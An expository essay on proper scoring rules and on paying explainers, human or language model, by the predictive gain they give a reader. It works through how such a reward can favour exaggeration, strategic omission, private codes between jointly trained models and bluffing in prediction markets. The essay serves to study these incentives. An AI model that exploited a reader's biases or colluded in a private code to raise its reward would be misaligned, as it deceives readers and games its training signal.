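# Rewarding explanations by predictive gain: what scoring rules do to honesty and completeness

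## How a scoring rule pays for a forecast, and how it can pay for an explanation

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a probability forecast and the actual outcome into a number. The forecaster gives a probability to each possible outcome, and the rule scores the forecast once the outcome is known. The score may be a sum of money, a place in a ranking, or a training signal for a machine-learning model. Scoring rules began in meteorology, where they were used to grade weather forecasts, and economists later adopted them to find out what people believe. They are appealing because the better rules guarantee that forecasters get their highest expected score by reporting the probabilities they really hold.

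A scoring rule can reward an explanation indirectly, by grading how it changes a reader's forecast. It can't score the explanation itself, because an explanation doesn't name an event that will either happen or not. Instead, the reader, called the receiver, makes one forecast without the explanation and another with it. Both forecasts are scored, and the writer, called the explainer, is rewarded with the difference. Either may be a person or a language model. Whether the scoring rule's guarantee still holds when the reward depends on a reader's forecast is an open question for any particular scheme, so it helps to state the guarantee exactly first.

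### Paying for a forecast

Some reasonable-looking formulas reward a forecaster for misreporting her beliefs. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives the example of a forecaster who believes that tomorrow has a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. Suppose her pay equals the probability she gave to whatever happens. If she reports honestly, she expects 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54. If she claims to be certain of sun, she gets 1 if it is sunny and nothing otherwise, so she expects 0.70.

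To say what a good rule does, write p for the forecaster's true probabilities, q for the ones she reports, and S(q, i) for her pay when outcome i happens. Her expected pay is

S(q, p) = Σᵢ pᵢ S(q, i).

The rule is proper if S(p, p) ≥ S(q, p) for every p and q, so that no lie beats the truth. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when q = p, so that every lie costs something. The difference matters, because a rule that pays zero whatever happens is proper too. (Usage varies. Neyman keeps the word "proper" for the strict kind, and some statisticians write scores as penalties, with low scores good. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat them as rewards, which is the natural choice when the subject is pay.)

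Two strictly proper rules do most of the work in practice. The older is the quadratic or Brier score, after Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. It charges the forecaster the squared distance between her forecast and the perfect forecast, the one that put 100% on what happened:

S(q, i) = −(1 − qᵢ)² − Σⱼ≠ᵢ qⱼ².

Under this rule, the honest weather forecaster expects a score of −0.46, and the one who claims to be certain of sun expects −0.60. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier as the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit, and John McCarthy with the first clear statement of properness, in 1956.

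The other is the log score, which dates back at least to I. J. Good in 1952. It is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened:

S(q, i) = ln qᵢ.

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The score is zero for a forecaster who put 100% on the right outcome and negative for everyone else. When there are more than two outcomes, the log score is the only proper rule, up to rescaling, that ignores how the forecaster spread her probability over the outcomes that did not happen. The penalty for overconfidence is severe, and someone who gave probability zero to an event that then occurs gets minus infinity. The log score is also attractive to people who work with language models because it is the negative of the cross-entropy loss that developers already use to train those models, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest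 performative predictions with proper scoring rules*.

### Why the log score makes honesty pay

The proof takes a few lines. Subtract what the forecaster expects from reporting q from what she expects from reporting her true belief p:

S(p, p) − S(q, p) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ − Σᵢ pᵢ ln qᵢ = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

The last expression has a name. It is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, of p from q, written KL(p‖q), and it is the expected price of the misreport. What remains is to show that the price is never negative. For any positive x, ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Put x = qᵢ/pᵢ and sum over the outcomes that p allows:

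−KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) ≤ Σᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ≤ 0.

Both inequalities become equalities only if q and p agree everywhere. Any departure from the truth therefore lowers the expected score, so the log score is strictly proper. If the weather forecaster shades her report to 90% sun, 5% cloud and 5% rain, her expected loss under the formula is 0.17 nats.

The same picture holds for any strictly proper rule. Let G(p) be the expected pay of an honest forecaster who believes p. G is strictly convex, so its graph is shaped like a bowl and lies above each tangent plane except where they touch. A forecaster who believes p but reports q has an expected pay equal to the height at p of the plane tangent to the graph at q, so she loses the gap between the graph and that plane. For the log score this gap is relative entropy, and for the Brier score it is squared distance. Conversely, the tangent planes of any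 strictly convex function define the payments of a strictly proper rule. McCarthy stated a version of this result in 1956, Leonard Savage gave the representation its usual name in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery proved it in a general form that also covers forecasts of continuous quantities.

In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled that Claude Shannon had put McCarthy's paper, "Measures of the value of information", in the *Proceedings of the National Academy*. The gap between bowl and plane is one such measure. Neyman notes that if new information moves a forecaster from q to a better-informed p, this gap is what the information was worth to her in expected score. For a log score multiplied by a constant b, the blog post *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information* interprets b as the price the payer offers for each unit of information about the outcome.

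### What the guarantee leaves out

A strictly proper scoring rule gets a forecaster to report what she believes, but it doesn't ensure that she learns much first. Noarov (2020), in *Will it Rain Tomorrow?*, imagines a company that hires an expert to forecast rain. The expert can run a simulation of the next day as often as he likes, at a fixed cost per run, and he stops when another run would add less to his expected pay than it costs. He reports honestly under any strictly proper rule, but the number of runs he makes depends on the rule. For the log score, Noarov's approximation for cheap simulations implies that an expert who is paid a dollar per nat and spends a fiftieth of a cent per run stops after about 50 runs, whatever the chance of rain, and that quadrupling his pay rate would only double the number of runs.

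The proof also assumes that the forecast does not influence the outcome, since the probabilities p stayed fixed while the report q varied. Oesterheld and colleagues study cases where it does. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers who see the prediction decide whether to withdraw their money. A published forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be accurate, because readers' reactions would produce exactly that probability. Under the log score, the forecaster expects about −0.33 nats at 10% or 90%, where the outcome is easier to predict, and about −0.67 at 60%. The forecaster therefore has a reason to prefer 10% or 90% to 60%, even though the run probably happens at 90%. The researchers also show that for every strictly proper rule, there are cases with only one accurate forecast in which some inaccurate forecast has a higher expected score.

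This caveat also applies to explanations, perhaps more strongly. People read explanations in order to act on them, and their actions may let the explainer influence the event that determines the explainer's pay.

### From the forecast to the explanation

Now let r₀ be the receiver's forecast without the explanation and r₁ the forecast with it. The predictive gain is the difference between the two scores. Under the log score, if outcome i happens, it comes to

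ln r₁(i) − ln r₀(i) = ln(r₁(i)/r₀(i)).

Suppose the true probabilities are p. The expected score of any forecast r is the expected score of a perfect forecaster minus KL(p‖r). The perfect forecaster's score appears in both terms and cancels, which leaves

expected predictive gain = KL(p‖r₀) − KL(p‖r₁).

The explainer's reward is the amount by which the explanation reduces the relative entropy between the truth and the receiver's forecast. The Brier score works the same way, with squared distance in place of relative entropy.

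Suppose an event has a true probability of 80%, and an explanation moves the receiver's estimate from 50% to 80%. If the event happens, the explainer gains ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 nats. If it does not, the explainer loses ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.92 nats. The expected gain is 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92, or about 0.19 nats. Even though the explanation brings the receiver to the true probability, it earns a negative reward one time in five, and that loss is larger than the usual gain. A single reward is therefore very weak evidence of a text's quality, and an average over many events is more reliable.

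The same sum for other landing points shows what the explainer is aiming at:

| Receiver's forecast after reading | Expected predictive gain (nats) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 |
| 60% | 0.10 |
| 65% | 0.14 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.15 |
| 95% | 0.05 |
| 99% | −0.24 |

The expected reward is highest when the receiver's forecast matches the true probability, and overselling a correct claim can do more harm than saying nothing. Because the rule is strictly proper, an explainer who believes the probability is 80% and could set the receiver's forecast directly would set it to 80%. But the explainer can only choose words, and the theorem doesn't cover how the receiver turns those words into a forecast.

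Subtracting the baseline does not by itself change which forecast is best, because the later forecast cannot affect the baseline and all the payments shift by the same amount. Dividing by a baseline can change the best forecast. Meteorologists often report "skill scores", which express the improvement over a reference forecast as a fraction of the largest possible improvement, and Gneiting and Raftery warn that these are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. With subtraction, though, the payment grows when r₀ gets worse, so an explainer with any influence over the first forecast could profit by spoiling it, and so could a receiver who shared in the gain. The payer needs a baseline that neither of them can influence.

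### Explanation as relief from surprise

One reason to call this a measure of *explanation* comes from Gärdenfors's *A Pragmatic Approach to Explanations*, first published in 1980, which bases its account of explanation on the listener's beliefs. Philosophers have mostly focused on laws or causes and given the listener a small part. On Gärdenfors's account, people ask for an explanation when something they know to be true is surprising given everything else they believe. A good answer would have made it less surprising by raising, in a non-trivial way, the probability that the listener would have assigned to the fact before learning it.

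So the same words can explain something to one person and not to another. Chajewska and Halpern (2013), in *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems*, retell his example of a Mr Johansson who has lung cancer. A close friend who knows that Johansson worked for years in asbestos manufacturing needs to hear how often asbestos workers get the disease. An expert on asbestos who has never met Johansson needs to hear only his occupation, and someone who knows neither fact needs to hear both.

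The link between explanatory power and the log score is almost exact. Gärdenfors measured explanatory power by subtracting the event's old probability from its new one, whereas Chajewska and Halpern prefer to divide the new by the old. A rise from 0.500001 to 0.51 and a rise from 0.000001 to 0.01 are about the same size as differences, but their ratios are 1.02 and 10,000, and the ratio seems much closer to what people mean by a powerful explanation. The logarithm of the ratio is the predictive gain when the event happens, which is 0.02 nats for the first rise and 9.2 for the second. Gärdenfors's listener already knows that the event occurred, so an account that would have made it look inevitable gets the highest possible score. Under a scoring rule, the receiver forecasts in advance and may be wrong, in which case the explainer loses score for having been too persuasive.

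In *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard define the goodness of an explanation as how much it increases the reward the listener can expect from acting. If the listener's only task is to state a probability, and the reward is the log score, this measure becomes expected predictive gain. However, they assume that the speaker is cooperative, which an explainer who works for pay may not be.

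The practical argument is simpler, and probably explains more of the interest. Grading a text is expensive and fallible. The grader has to understand the subject, and may reward fluency or confidence, or simply agreement with what the grader already thought. Predictive gain needs no opinion of the text at all, only two forecasts and an outcome. Where the receiver is a language model, a computer can produce both forecasts cheaply and as often as anyone likes. (Prediction markets use the same arithmetic to pay traders for moving a price.)

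### Does honesty pay, does completeness pay, and what escapes the reward?

Economists call a mechanism incentive compatible when the behaviour its designer wants is also the behaviour that earns the highest reward. The designer wants forecasts to give honest probabilities, and wants explanations to be at least honest and complete. An honest explanation asserts nothing that the explainer believes is false. A complete explanation includes everything the explainer knows that bears on the forecast. An explanation can be honest but incomplete, and a careful selection of true facts may mislead as much as a lie. Both properties depend on what the explainer knows, so an ignorant explainer can easily satisfy both, and the problem of effort that Noarov describes remains.

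A scoring rule can reward an explainer for lying. In the table's example, suppose the receiver habitually discounts what explainers say. If the explainer truthfully says the evidence supports 80%, the receiver moves to 65%, and the explainer expects a reward of 0.14 nats. If the explainer falsely says it supports 95%, the receiver moves to 80%, and the expected reward rises to 0.19 nats. The exaggeration improves both the receiver's forecast and the explainer's expected reward, but it is still a lie. Receiver exploitation means raising the reward by working on the receiver's errors or habits when the truth would earn less.

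A receiver who notices the habit will adjust, and the explainer will adjust in turn, so it is often useful to look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no participant gains by changing only their own. Honest writing and trusting reading can be an equilibrium, but so can a private code, in which the receiver recovers information that the words do not mean. If the explainer always writes "rain" for sun and "sun" for rain, and the receiver always swaps them back, the forecasts are excellent and earn full pay, and neither side gains by switching to plain English alone. A proof that honesty is *an* equilibrium is therefore weaker than the guarantee for forecasts, where honesty is best whatever anyone else does. Peer prediction, which pays people for reports when no outcome is available to check, offers the weaker guarantee.

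Adding information to an explanation can never lower the expected score if the receiver is ideal, meaning one who starts from the right prior beliefs and draws the right conclusion from whatever the text reveals. This is because the bowl is convex, so spreading a forecast out into better-informed ones raises the average height. With a real receiver, more information can lower the expected score. Suppose the full account includes a minor objection to which the receiver gives far too much weight, and so ends at 60%, while an account without the objection brings the receiver to 80%. Leaving the objection out nearly doubles the expected reward.

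The score also ignores anything that makes no difference to the forecast. Chajewska and Halpern list several problems with Gärdenfors's definition, and most of them have a counterpart here. Under that definition, "It happened, and the coin landed heads" has the highest possible explanatory power for whatever happened. Similarly, an explainer who already knows the outcome can get the maximum score by announcing it. Irrelevant additions don't lower the score, even if they are false. The score also gives no special credit for causes. A symptom raises the probability of a disease without explaining why the patient has it. A barometer reading likewise helps someone forecast the weather but is a poor answer to why it is raining, since, as Halpern and Pearl remark in *Causes and Explanations* (2005), making the barometer rise would not stop the rain.

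True causal information can be more useful to the receiver than its score reflects. Harding and colleagues describe Bob, who asks why a house with a thatched roof burned down after a drought. He considers four causal stories equally likely: the roof alone, the drought alone, both needed together, or either enough. In fact the fire needed both. Telling him that the roof was a cause rules out one false story, and so does telling him that the drought was. Either answer raises the probability of the true story from 1/4 to 1/3, a gain of 0.29 nats. But Bob lives under thatch himself and is wondering whether to replace it, so the answer about the roof is more useful to him, even though a log score on the causal question rewards both answers equally.

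## One speaker and one listener: when the truth is the best-paid message

The simplest case has one explainer, one receiver and one question. Suppose a mechanic has looked over a car before its annual inspection, and the owner wants to know whether it will pass. The mechanic writes a few sentences, the owner gives a probability, and after the inspection the mechanic receives the owner's predictive gain under the log score as a reward. Economists have analysed games like this since the early 1980s, though mostly with explainers who have some goal other than making the receiver accurate.

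The evidence is easiest to handle as odds. If cars that pass have new brakes four times as often as cars that fail, learning that a car has new brakes multiplies its odds of passing by 4. An owner who starts at 50%, or 1 to 1, should then move to 4 to 1, or 80%. The factors for independent facts multiply, so if the car also has an oil leak, which halves the odds, the owner should end at 2 to 1, or 67%.

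### A receiver who reads perfectly

An ideal owner reasons by Bayes' rule and knows the mechanic's strategy, meaning which text she would write for each set of facts. Her pay is his score minus a baseline that neither of them can change, so both want his score to be as high as possible. If she writes down everything she knows and he believes it, his forecast becomes the one she would make herself, and no other forecast has a higher expected score given what she knows. Full disclosure is therefore an equilibrium. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT economics course, gives the general result that whenever sender and receiver have the same preferences, an equilibrium exists in which the sender reveals everything.

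Wolitzky also notes that games of this kind always have a "babbling" equilibrium. If the mechanic writes the same text whatever she finds, the owner is right to ignore it. If he ignores it, she earns zero whatever she writes, so she has no reason to change. Both would do better under full disclosure, but neither can bring it about by changing strategy alone.

Private codes, like the one that swaps "rain" and "sun", are equilibria too. Sobel (2019) shows in *Lying and Deception in Games* that when messages don't directly affect payoffs, one can shuffle the messages of any equilibrium, adjust the receiver's reading to match, and get another equilibrium with the same results. A common language rules out private codes only if the two sides expect each other to use words in the accepted way, and then do so. That is a safe assumption for a mechanic and a car owner, but private codes are more of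 a worry between two models trained together.

The essay *Model explanations should be pragmatic, with RSA and RL* gives a formula that makes the problem easy to see. For an ideal receiver, the probability of outcome y after reading explanation e is

P(y | e) = [P(e | y) / P(e)] × P(y).

When y happens, the predictive gain is the logarithm of P(e | y)/P(e). P(e | y) is how often the explainer writes e when y is going to happen, and P(e) is how often she writes it overall. The formula depends only on these frequencies, not on what e means in English. If she would write e equally often whether or not y was going to happen, the fraction is 1 and e earns nothing.

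### What happens when interests differ

The standard results in this field concern senders whose interests differ from the listener's, and they show how much conflict the mechanic's pay removes. In "cheap talk", the sender can say anything without penalty and nobody can check it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, found that a sender with different interests in effect divides the possibilities into ranges and reports only which range the truth lies in.

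Wolitzky works through a version with numbers. The truth is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The receiver wants to estimate it exactly, the sender wants the estimate to be too high by b, and each loses the squared distance from what they want. If b is zero, the sender's loss is just the receiver's squared error, so the game closely resembles rewarding predictive gain. Suppose instead that b is 0.05. If the receiver believes the sender's reports, the sender will add 0.05 to the truth. A receiver who knows this will subtract it, so the sender will add more, and precise reports become worthless. The sender can still credibly report a range that contains the truth, but each range has to be 4b wider than the one below it. Even this small bias therefore removes most of the detail, leaving at most three ranges: 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47, and 0.47 to 1.

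In the other classic model, the speaker can withhold information but can't lie. Milgrom (1981), *Good News and Bad News*, describes a salesman on commission who has several pieces of data about a product and can show or hide any of them. In equilibrium, the buyer assumes that whatever is withheld is as bad as it could be, so the salesman does best to disclose everything that matters. This result requires a buyer who can tell that something is missing and is suspicious enough to assume the worst. In laboratory versions of the game, people are often not suspicious enough, and the result then fails.

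*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes the two models as the extremes of a continuum, and a mechanic's note is somewhere between them. The mechanic can attach the receipt for the brakes, but the owner can't check her claim that she saw nothing else wrong.

A second result of Milgrom's bears more directly on explanations because it allows for limited attention. If the buyer can take in only k items, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman shows the k most favourable. An explainer who wants the receiver to be accurate has no reason to select this way. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (2022) studies senders who can pass on only one anecdote. When the sender and receiver have the same preferences, there is an equilibrium in which the sender picks the anecdote closest to her own estimate of the truth, whereas a sufficiently biased sender picks the most extreme one she has. So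 rewarding predictive gain seems to improve the selection of facts, at least when receivers know how to interpret them.

### Any two texts that produce the same forecast earn the same

The text affects the predictive gain only through the forecast the receiver makes after reading it. Two texts that lead to the same forecast therefore get the same reward whatever the outcome, even if one is true and the other false. A true text can get a higher reward than a false one, but only by leading to a better forecast.

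It doesn't favour reasons over bare conclusions either. Wolitzky points out that in any cheap-talk game you can replace each message with a plain statement of the response it produces without changing anything. The mechanic could write "80%" and earn as much from a trusting owner as she would for a page about brakes.

Giving reasons starts to improve the mechanic's expected score when the owner has information that she can't see. Suppose he already knows about the new brakes and is at 80%. If she writes only "80%", he may take it for separate evidence, multiply the two sets of 4-to-1 odds, and end at 94%, which lowers her expected score by 0.115 nats. If she writes "80%, because the brakes are new", he sees that they are relying on the same fact and stays at 80%, so she loses nothing.

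More complete explanations also earn a higher reward, but the last details add almost nothing. A fact that moves an ideal owner from a correct 80% to a correct 81% is worth about 0.0003 nats. Harding and colleagues subtract a penalty for producing and processing each message, and with even a tiny penalty, an explainer does better to leave such facts out. This is mostly harmless, since the owner barely needs them, but it means that explanations will in practice be complete only down to some level of detail.

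### When the receiver misreads

A lie can earn the highest reward when the receiver misreads evidence, as the habitual discounter in the previous section did. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2026) value an explanation by how much it improves performance on a specified decision task. One of their measures is an upper bound on how well any agent could perform with the explanation. Comparing readers' actual performance with that bound separates what a text contains from what readers get out of it.

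An owner who discounts mechanics' reports might give them half their proper weight. Weight here means the logarithm of the odds, so he takes the square root of the reported odds, reading 4 to 1 as 2 to 1 and 16 to 1 as 4 to 1. The mechanic knows only about the brakes, and that evidence is worth 4 to 1. If she reports it accurately, he moves to 67% and she expects a reward of 0.149 nats. If she reports 16 to 1, he moves to 80% and she expects 0.193 nats, the same as if she had reported accurately to an ideal reader. Exaggerating therefore raises her expected reward by 0.044 nats.

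Now let the mechanic know about both the brakes (4 to 1) and the oil leak (1 to 2), so that the correct forecast is 67%. This owner reads the brakes correctly but is terrified of leaks, and treats 1 to 2 as 1 to 8. Her options look like this:

| What the mechanic reports | Owner's forecast | Expected predictive gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Both facts, accurately | 33% | −0.174 |
| Nothing | 50% | 0.000 |
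| The brakes only | 80% | 0.008 |
| The brakes at 16 to 1, the leak accurately | 67% | 0.057 |
| The brakes accurately, the leak played down until he reads it as 1 to 2 | 67% | 0.057 |

The true and complete report earns her the lowest reward of the five, less than she would get for saying nothing. Mentioning only the brakes earns a little, because the owner's forecast then overshoots. The two reports with the highest reward are both lies, and they tie because they produce the same forecast.

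Omitting the leak beats disclosing it as soon as the owner reads 1 to 2 as anything worse than about 1 to 3.8, which is roughly twice its proper weight. The owner doesn't have to be terrified to overreact that much, and I wouldn't be surprised if an ordinary reader did.

Extra information can't hurt an ideal receiver, but *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) points out that the usual argument for this is inconclusive when the receiver acts on a distorted belief. In its examples, a receiver may end up better or worse off when the sender knows how large the distortion is. The mechanic's pay removes part of that danger, because on the question that determines her pay, she can profit from knowing the owner's biases only by making him more accurate.

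### When such a lie is harmless, and when it isn't

Sobel separates lying from deceiving. A message deceives if another available message would have left the receiver with beliefs closer to the truth. A seller's puffery is a lie, but it deceives nobody because buyers expect it and discount it. By this standard, the mechanic's "16 to 1" is harmless to the owner who halves everything, and her accurate "4 to 1" is the more misleading report.

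The arrangement can last even if the owner tracks the results. When the mechanic writes 16 to 1 and he says 80%, about 80% of the cars pass, so he has no reason to change how he reads her reports. If she had been accurate from the start, he would have noticed that cars he put at 67% were passing 80% of the time, and learned to trust her. Once he trusts her, exaggeration earns her only 0.078 nats, against 0.193 for the truth. Whether she ends up exaggerating or telling the truth therefore depends on who adapts first.

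Omission is harder to correct through experience. If the mechanic never mentions leaks, the owner's 80% estimate for cars with new brakes is right on average, since some have leaks and some don't. He therefore sees no sign that anything is missing. He also never sees how cars with reported leaks turn out, so he never learns that he fears leaks too much. As long as he does, the mechanic earns more by not mentioning them.

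A speaker can gain by exaggerating when her readers interpret her differently. Suppose the mechanic posts one report for many owners, half of whom take her literally while the other half discount her claims. Her reward is highest if she claims about 5.6 to 1, which moves the literal readers to 85% and the discounters to 70%, when the right answer for everyone is 80%. Some exaggeration raises her reward however few discounters there are. A slight overshoot barely lowers her reward from the literal readers, because their reward curve is flat at its top, and it raises her reward from the discounters by moving them closer to 80%.

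Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, analyse a biased sender facing a mixed audience. In their main example, the sender wants the audience's average response to exceed the truth by b. A fraction α of the audience believes every word, and the rest account for the sender's bias. In equilibrium the sender overstates the truth by b/α. Suppose a stock is worth 100, an analyst wants the market's average estimate to be 105, and a quarter of investors are credulous. The analyst announces 120. The credulous investors believe it, the others correctly infer 100, and the average is 105. If only a tenth are credulous, the analyst announces 150, so each credulous investor is misled by more.

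When b is zero, the overstatement disappears. An explainer rewarded for predictive gain has no motive to exploit readers merely because they believe her, which is probably the best argument for this reward. She is tempted to distort the truth when readers misread her, including when they believe her too little.

A payer could also fine false statements. Even a small fine would break ties in favour of the truth, but it would have to exceed 0.044 nats to make the accurate report pay more than "16 to 1" in the first example. But *Truth and Deception* (2026) finds that when the receiver can't fully observe the sender's motives, raising the cost of lying may increase or decrease how much the receiver learns.

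Finally, the owner may use the explanation for something else. If he decides to drive the car across a continent, he needs to know about the leak. Or he might tell a buyer that the mechanic gave it 16 to 1, without adding that he never believes her figures. Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025), in *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, propose that word of mouth tends to preserve claims while dropping information about their reliability. A lie that was harmless to one reader because he discounted it can then mislead the next reader. The mechanic is paid only for the inspection, so none of this affects her pay.

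### People paid for their listeners' accuracy

The choice of what to reward makes a large difference to honesty. In the experiment in *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs* (2021), senders were rewarded when receivers rated their messages as likely to be true. They sent more false messages when the falsehood suited the receiver's political party. A bonus based on predictive gain would penalize this flattery, because a receiver who becomes surer of something false makes worse forecasts.

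In *Explanations*, Graeber, Roth and Schesch (2024) tested an arrangement much closer to the mechanic's contract. They gave American participants 15 financial questions, such as whether actively managed funds outperform passive ones after fees. The speakers recorded an explanation for each answer, and 466 of them produced 6,910 usable recordings, with a median length of 26 seconds. Each speaker had a 10% chance of being eligible for a $10 bonus, paid if a randomly matched listener then answered one randomly chosen question correctly. Listeners knew about the bonus. It rewarded correct answers rather than good probabilities, but it gave speaker and listener the same goal.

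The 1,103 listeners first answered each question themselves. They then either saw a speaker's answer or saw it and heard the explanation, and answered again. Seeing only the answer raised accuracy from 55.4% to 59.5%. Hearing the explanation as well raised it from 55.2% to 62.7%, an improvement 82% larger. (Graeber, Roth and Schesch (2026), in a later version of *Explanations*, describe the average effect more modestly, writing that explanations "somewhat" improve accuracy.)

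The whole benefit of explanations came from listeners who started out wrong and were paired with a speaker who was right. They switched to the correct answer 42.8% of the time when they saw only the speaker's answer, and 55.8% when they also saw the explanation. Among listeners who started out right and were paired with a speaker who was wrong, 23.1% switched to the wrong answer without an explanation and 22.9% with one. On average, explaining a wrong answer didn't make it more persuasive, but it didn't help listeners notice the mistake either.

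Some bad arguments were quite persuasive. On the question about funds, 57.2% of explanations for the wrong answer mentioned that active managers can react quickly to the market, compared with 2.9% of explanations for the right one. This argument was among the most effective at drawing people away from a correct answer. The speakers who used it may well have been honest, and they could not have learned from the bonus that they were wrong.

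The experiment is weaker evidence about incentives than about explanations. Every speaker in the main experiment had the same kind of bonus, so there is no differently paid group to compare them with. The stakes were also tiny. Each recording had a 1 in 150 chance of deciding a $10 bonus, so it was worth at most 7 cents, and raising a listener's chance of a correct answer by 7.5 percentage points was worth about half a cent. About 13% of recordings only restated the question or the answer.

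Richness influenced listeners most. The researchers had GPT-4 rate each explanation from 0 to 10 for how detailed, comprehensive, well structured and nuanced it was. The full definition, printed in *Annotation Scheme and Survey Instructions for "Explanations"* (Graeber, Roth and Schesch, 2025), doesn't mention truth. Explanations of correct answers were 0.76 standard deviations richer than explanations of wrong ones, and this gap accounted for about 60% of the difference in their effects. One standard deviation more richness was associated with an 11.8 percentage point higher rate of imitation.

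Richness was a useful cue here because the speakers who knew the answer had more to say. The researchers warn that this link might weaken or reverse when speakers want to persuade, and they cite political conspiracy theories as explanations that are often very rich. An accuracy bonus doesn't fully remove the problem. If richness itself persuades listeners, a speaker confident of the right answer can raise the expected bonus by adding impressive detail, and the bonus is the same whether or not the detail is true.

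## Traders paid for improving a shared forecast

Often several people each know part of the answer to a question, and a sponsor wants one forecast that uses everything they know. The usual tool is a prediction market, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. If a contract on a product shipping on time trades at 70 cents, the traders together put the chance at roughly 70%.

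Ordinary markets work poorly when few people know anything about an event. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) describes the extreme case, in which one person knows something and everyone else knows that they know nothing. Nobody sensible will bet against that person, so the information never enters the market price. A scoring rule can easily pay a lone expert, but with ten experts it leaves the sponsor with ten forecasts and no good way to merge them. Hanson's "market scoring rule" works with either one expert or many.

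### One forecast that anyone can change

The sponsor posts a starting forecast r₀, and anyone may replace the current forecast with a new one at any time. Once outcome i is known, the trader who changed the forecast from rₜ₋₁ to rₜ receives

S(rₜ, i) − S(rₜ₋₁, i).

Each trader's payment is the predictive gain over the previous trader's forecast. This payment can be negative, so traders have to show in advance that they can cover their largest possible loss.

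Suppose the sponsor offers $100 per nat under the log score and starts a yes-or-no question at 50%. Three traders then move the forecast:

| Move | Pay if the event happens | Pay if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | $18 | −$22 |
| 60% to 90% | $41 | −$139 |
| 90% to 80% | −$12 | $69 |
| Total | $47 | −$92 |

The totals are what a single trader would have received for moving the forecast from 50% to 80%. Each intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so after n trades the sum telescopes:

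Σₜ [S(rₜ, i) − S(rₜ₋₁, i)] = S(rₙ, i) − S(r₀, i).

The sponsor therefore pays only for the change in score between the first forecast and the last. With the log score at b dollars per nat, the sponsor can lose at most b ln k on a question with k equally likely answers, which is $69 in the example. Paying a thousand traders costs no more than paying one, a point Hanson (2007) also makes in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*.

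A trader who acts only once can't change the forecast she replaces, so under a strictly proper rule she maximizes her expected profit by reporting what she believes. That profit is b times the relative entropy between her belief and the old forecast, so she has a reason to trade whenever the two differ.

The argument assumes that a trader reports only once. In an endnote, Hanson concedes that it ignores how a report may influence other people's later reports, and through them the reporter's own later profits. A trader who returns is paid according to how much she improves a forecast that she helped to set.

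### Bluffing and silence

In *Gaming Prediction Markets*, Chen, Dimitrov, Hanson and colleagues (2010) work out what such traders do. In their basic case, Alice trades, then Bob, then Alice again, under the log score. Bob has only one turn, so he reports honestly. Alice can usually work out what he knew from his forecast, so she finishes at the forecast that uses both traders' information. This fixes the total they earn together, so Alice wants her first trade to leave Bob as little of it as possible.

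In one of their examples, Alice and Bob each toss a coin in private, and the market forecasts whether both landed heads. With fair coins, the forecast starts at 25%. If Alice has tails, she knows the answer is no and can move the forecast to zero, gaining 0.29 nats. She can instead bluff by raising it to 50%, as she would if she had heads. She loses 0.41 nats on the bluff, but if Bob has heads he will raise the forecast further, and on her second turn she can drop it to zero and profit from his mistake.

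If Bob believed Alice completely, he would move the forecast to 100%, and the log score would then give her an unlimited gain from bluffing. So complete trust can't be part of an equilibrium. Chen and colleagues find an equilibrium in which Alice bluffs a third of the time when she has tails (the fraction depends on the coin), and Bob moves the forecast only to 75% when he has heads. A bluff then wins her 1.39 nats half the time. After subtracting the cost of bluffing, her average gain is 0.29 nats, the same as she would earn by being honest.

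In that equilibrium, Alice can open only by reporting honestly or by claiming heads. If she could also say nothing, and Bob expected her to, she would earn even more, 0.35 nats. The researchers prove that when the traders' signals are independent, as two coin tosses are, saying nothing is the opening that leaves Bob the least to gain.

To bluff in this market, Alice has to put a bad forecast on the record and pay for it. She pays nothing if she stays silent or makes a false remark without trading. Anyone who writes explanations alongside a market that scores only forecasts can likewise make false remarks without paying for them.

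### When honesty comes early

Whether Alice should speak at once depends on how her information combines with Bob's. In *Informational Substitutes*, Chen and Waggoner (2017) borrow two terms from economics. Signals are substitutes if each is worth less once the other is known, and complements if each is worth more. For someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, a barometer reading and a look at the clouds are probably substitutes. Temperature and dew point tend to be complements, because rain is likely when the two are close together, and you can't tell whether they are from either one alone.

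If the signals are substitutes, Alice should disclose immediately, because her disclosure makes Bob's information less valuable. If they are complements, she should wait, because her disclosure makes his information more valuable. Chen and Waggoner prove this for any number of traders. With strict substitutes, traders reveal what they know as early as possible in every equilibrium. With strict complements, they delay as long as possible in every equilibrium that doesn't rely on empty threats. The converses also hold. For example, if signals are not substitutes, then for some order of trading there is no equilibrium in which everyone reveals immediately. The definitions of substitutes and complements have to cover partial and noisy disclosures as well as complete ones, since traders may choose to reveal only part of what they know.

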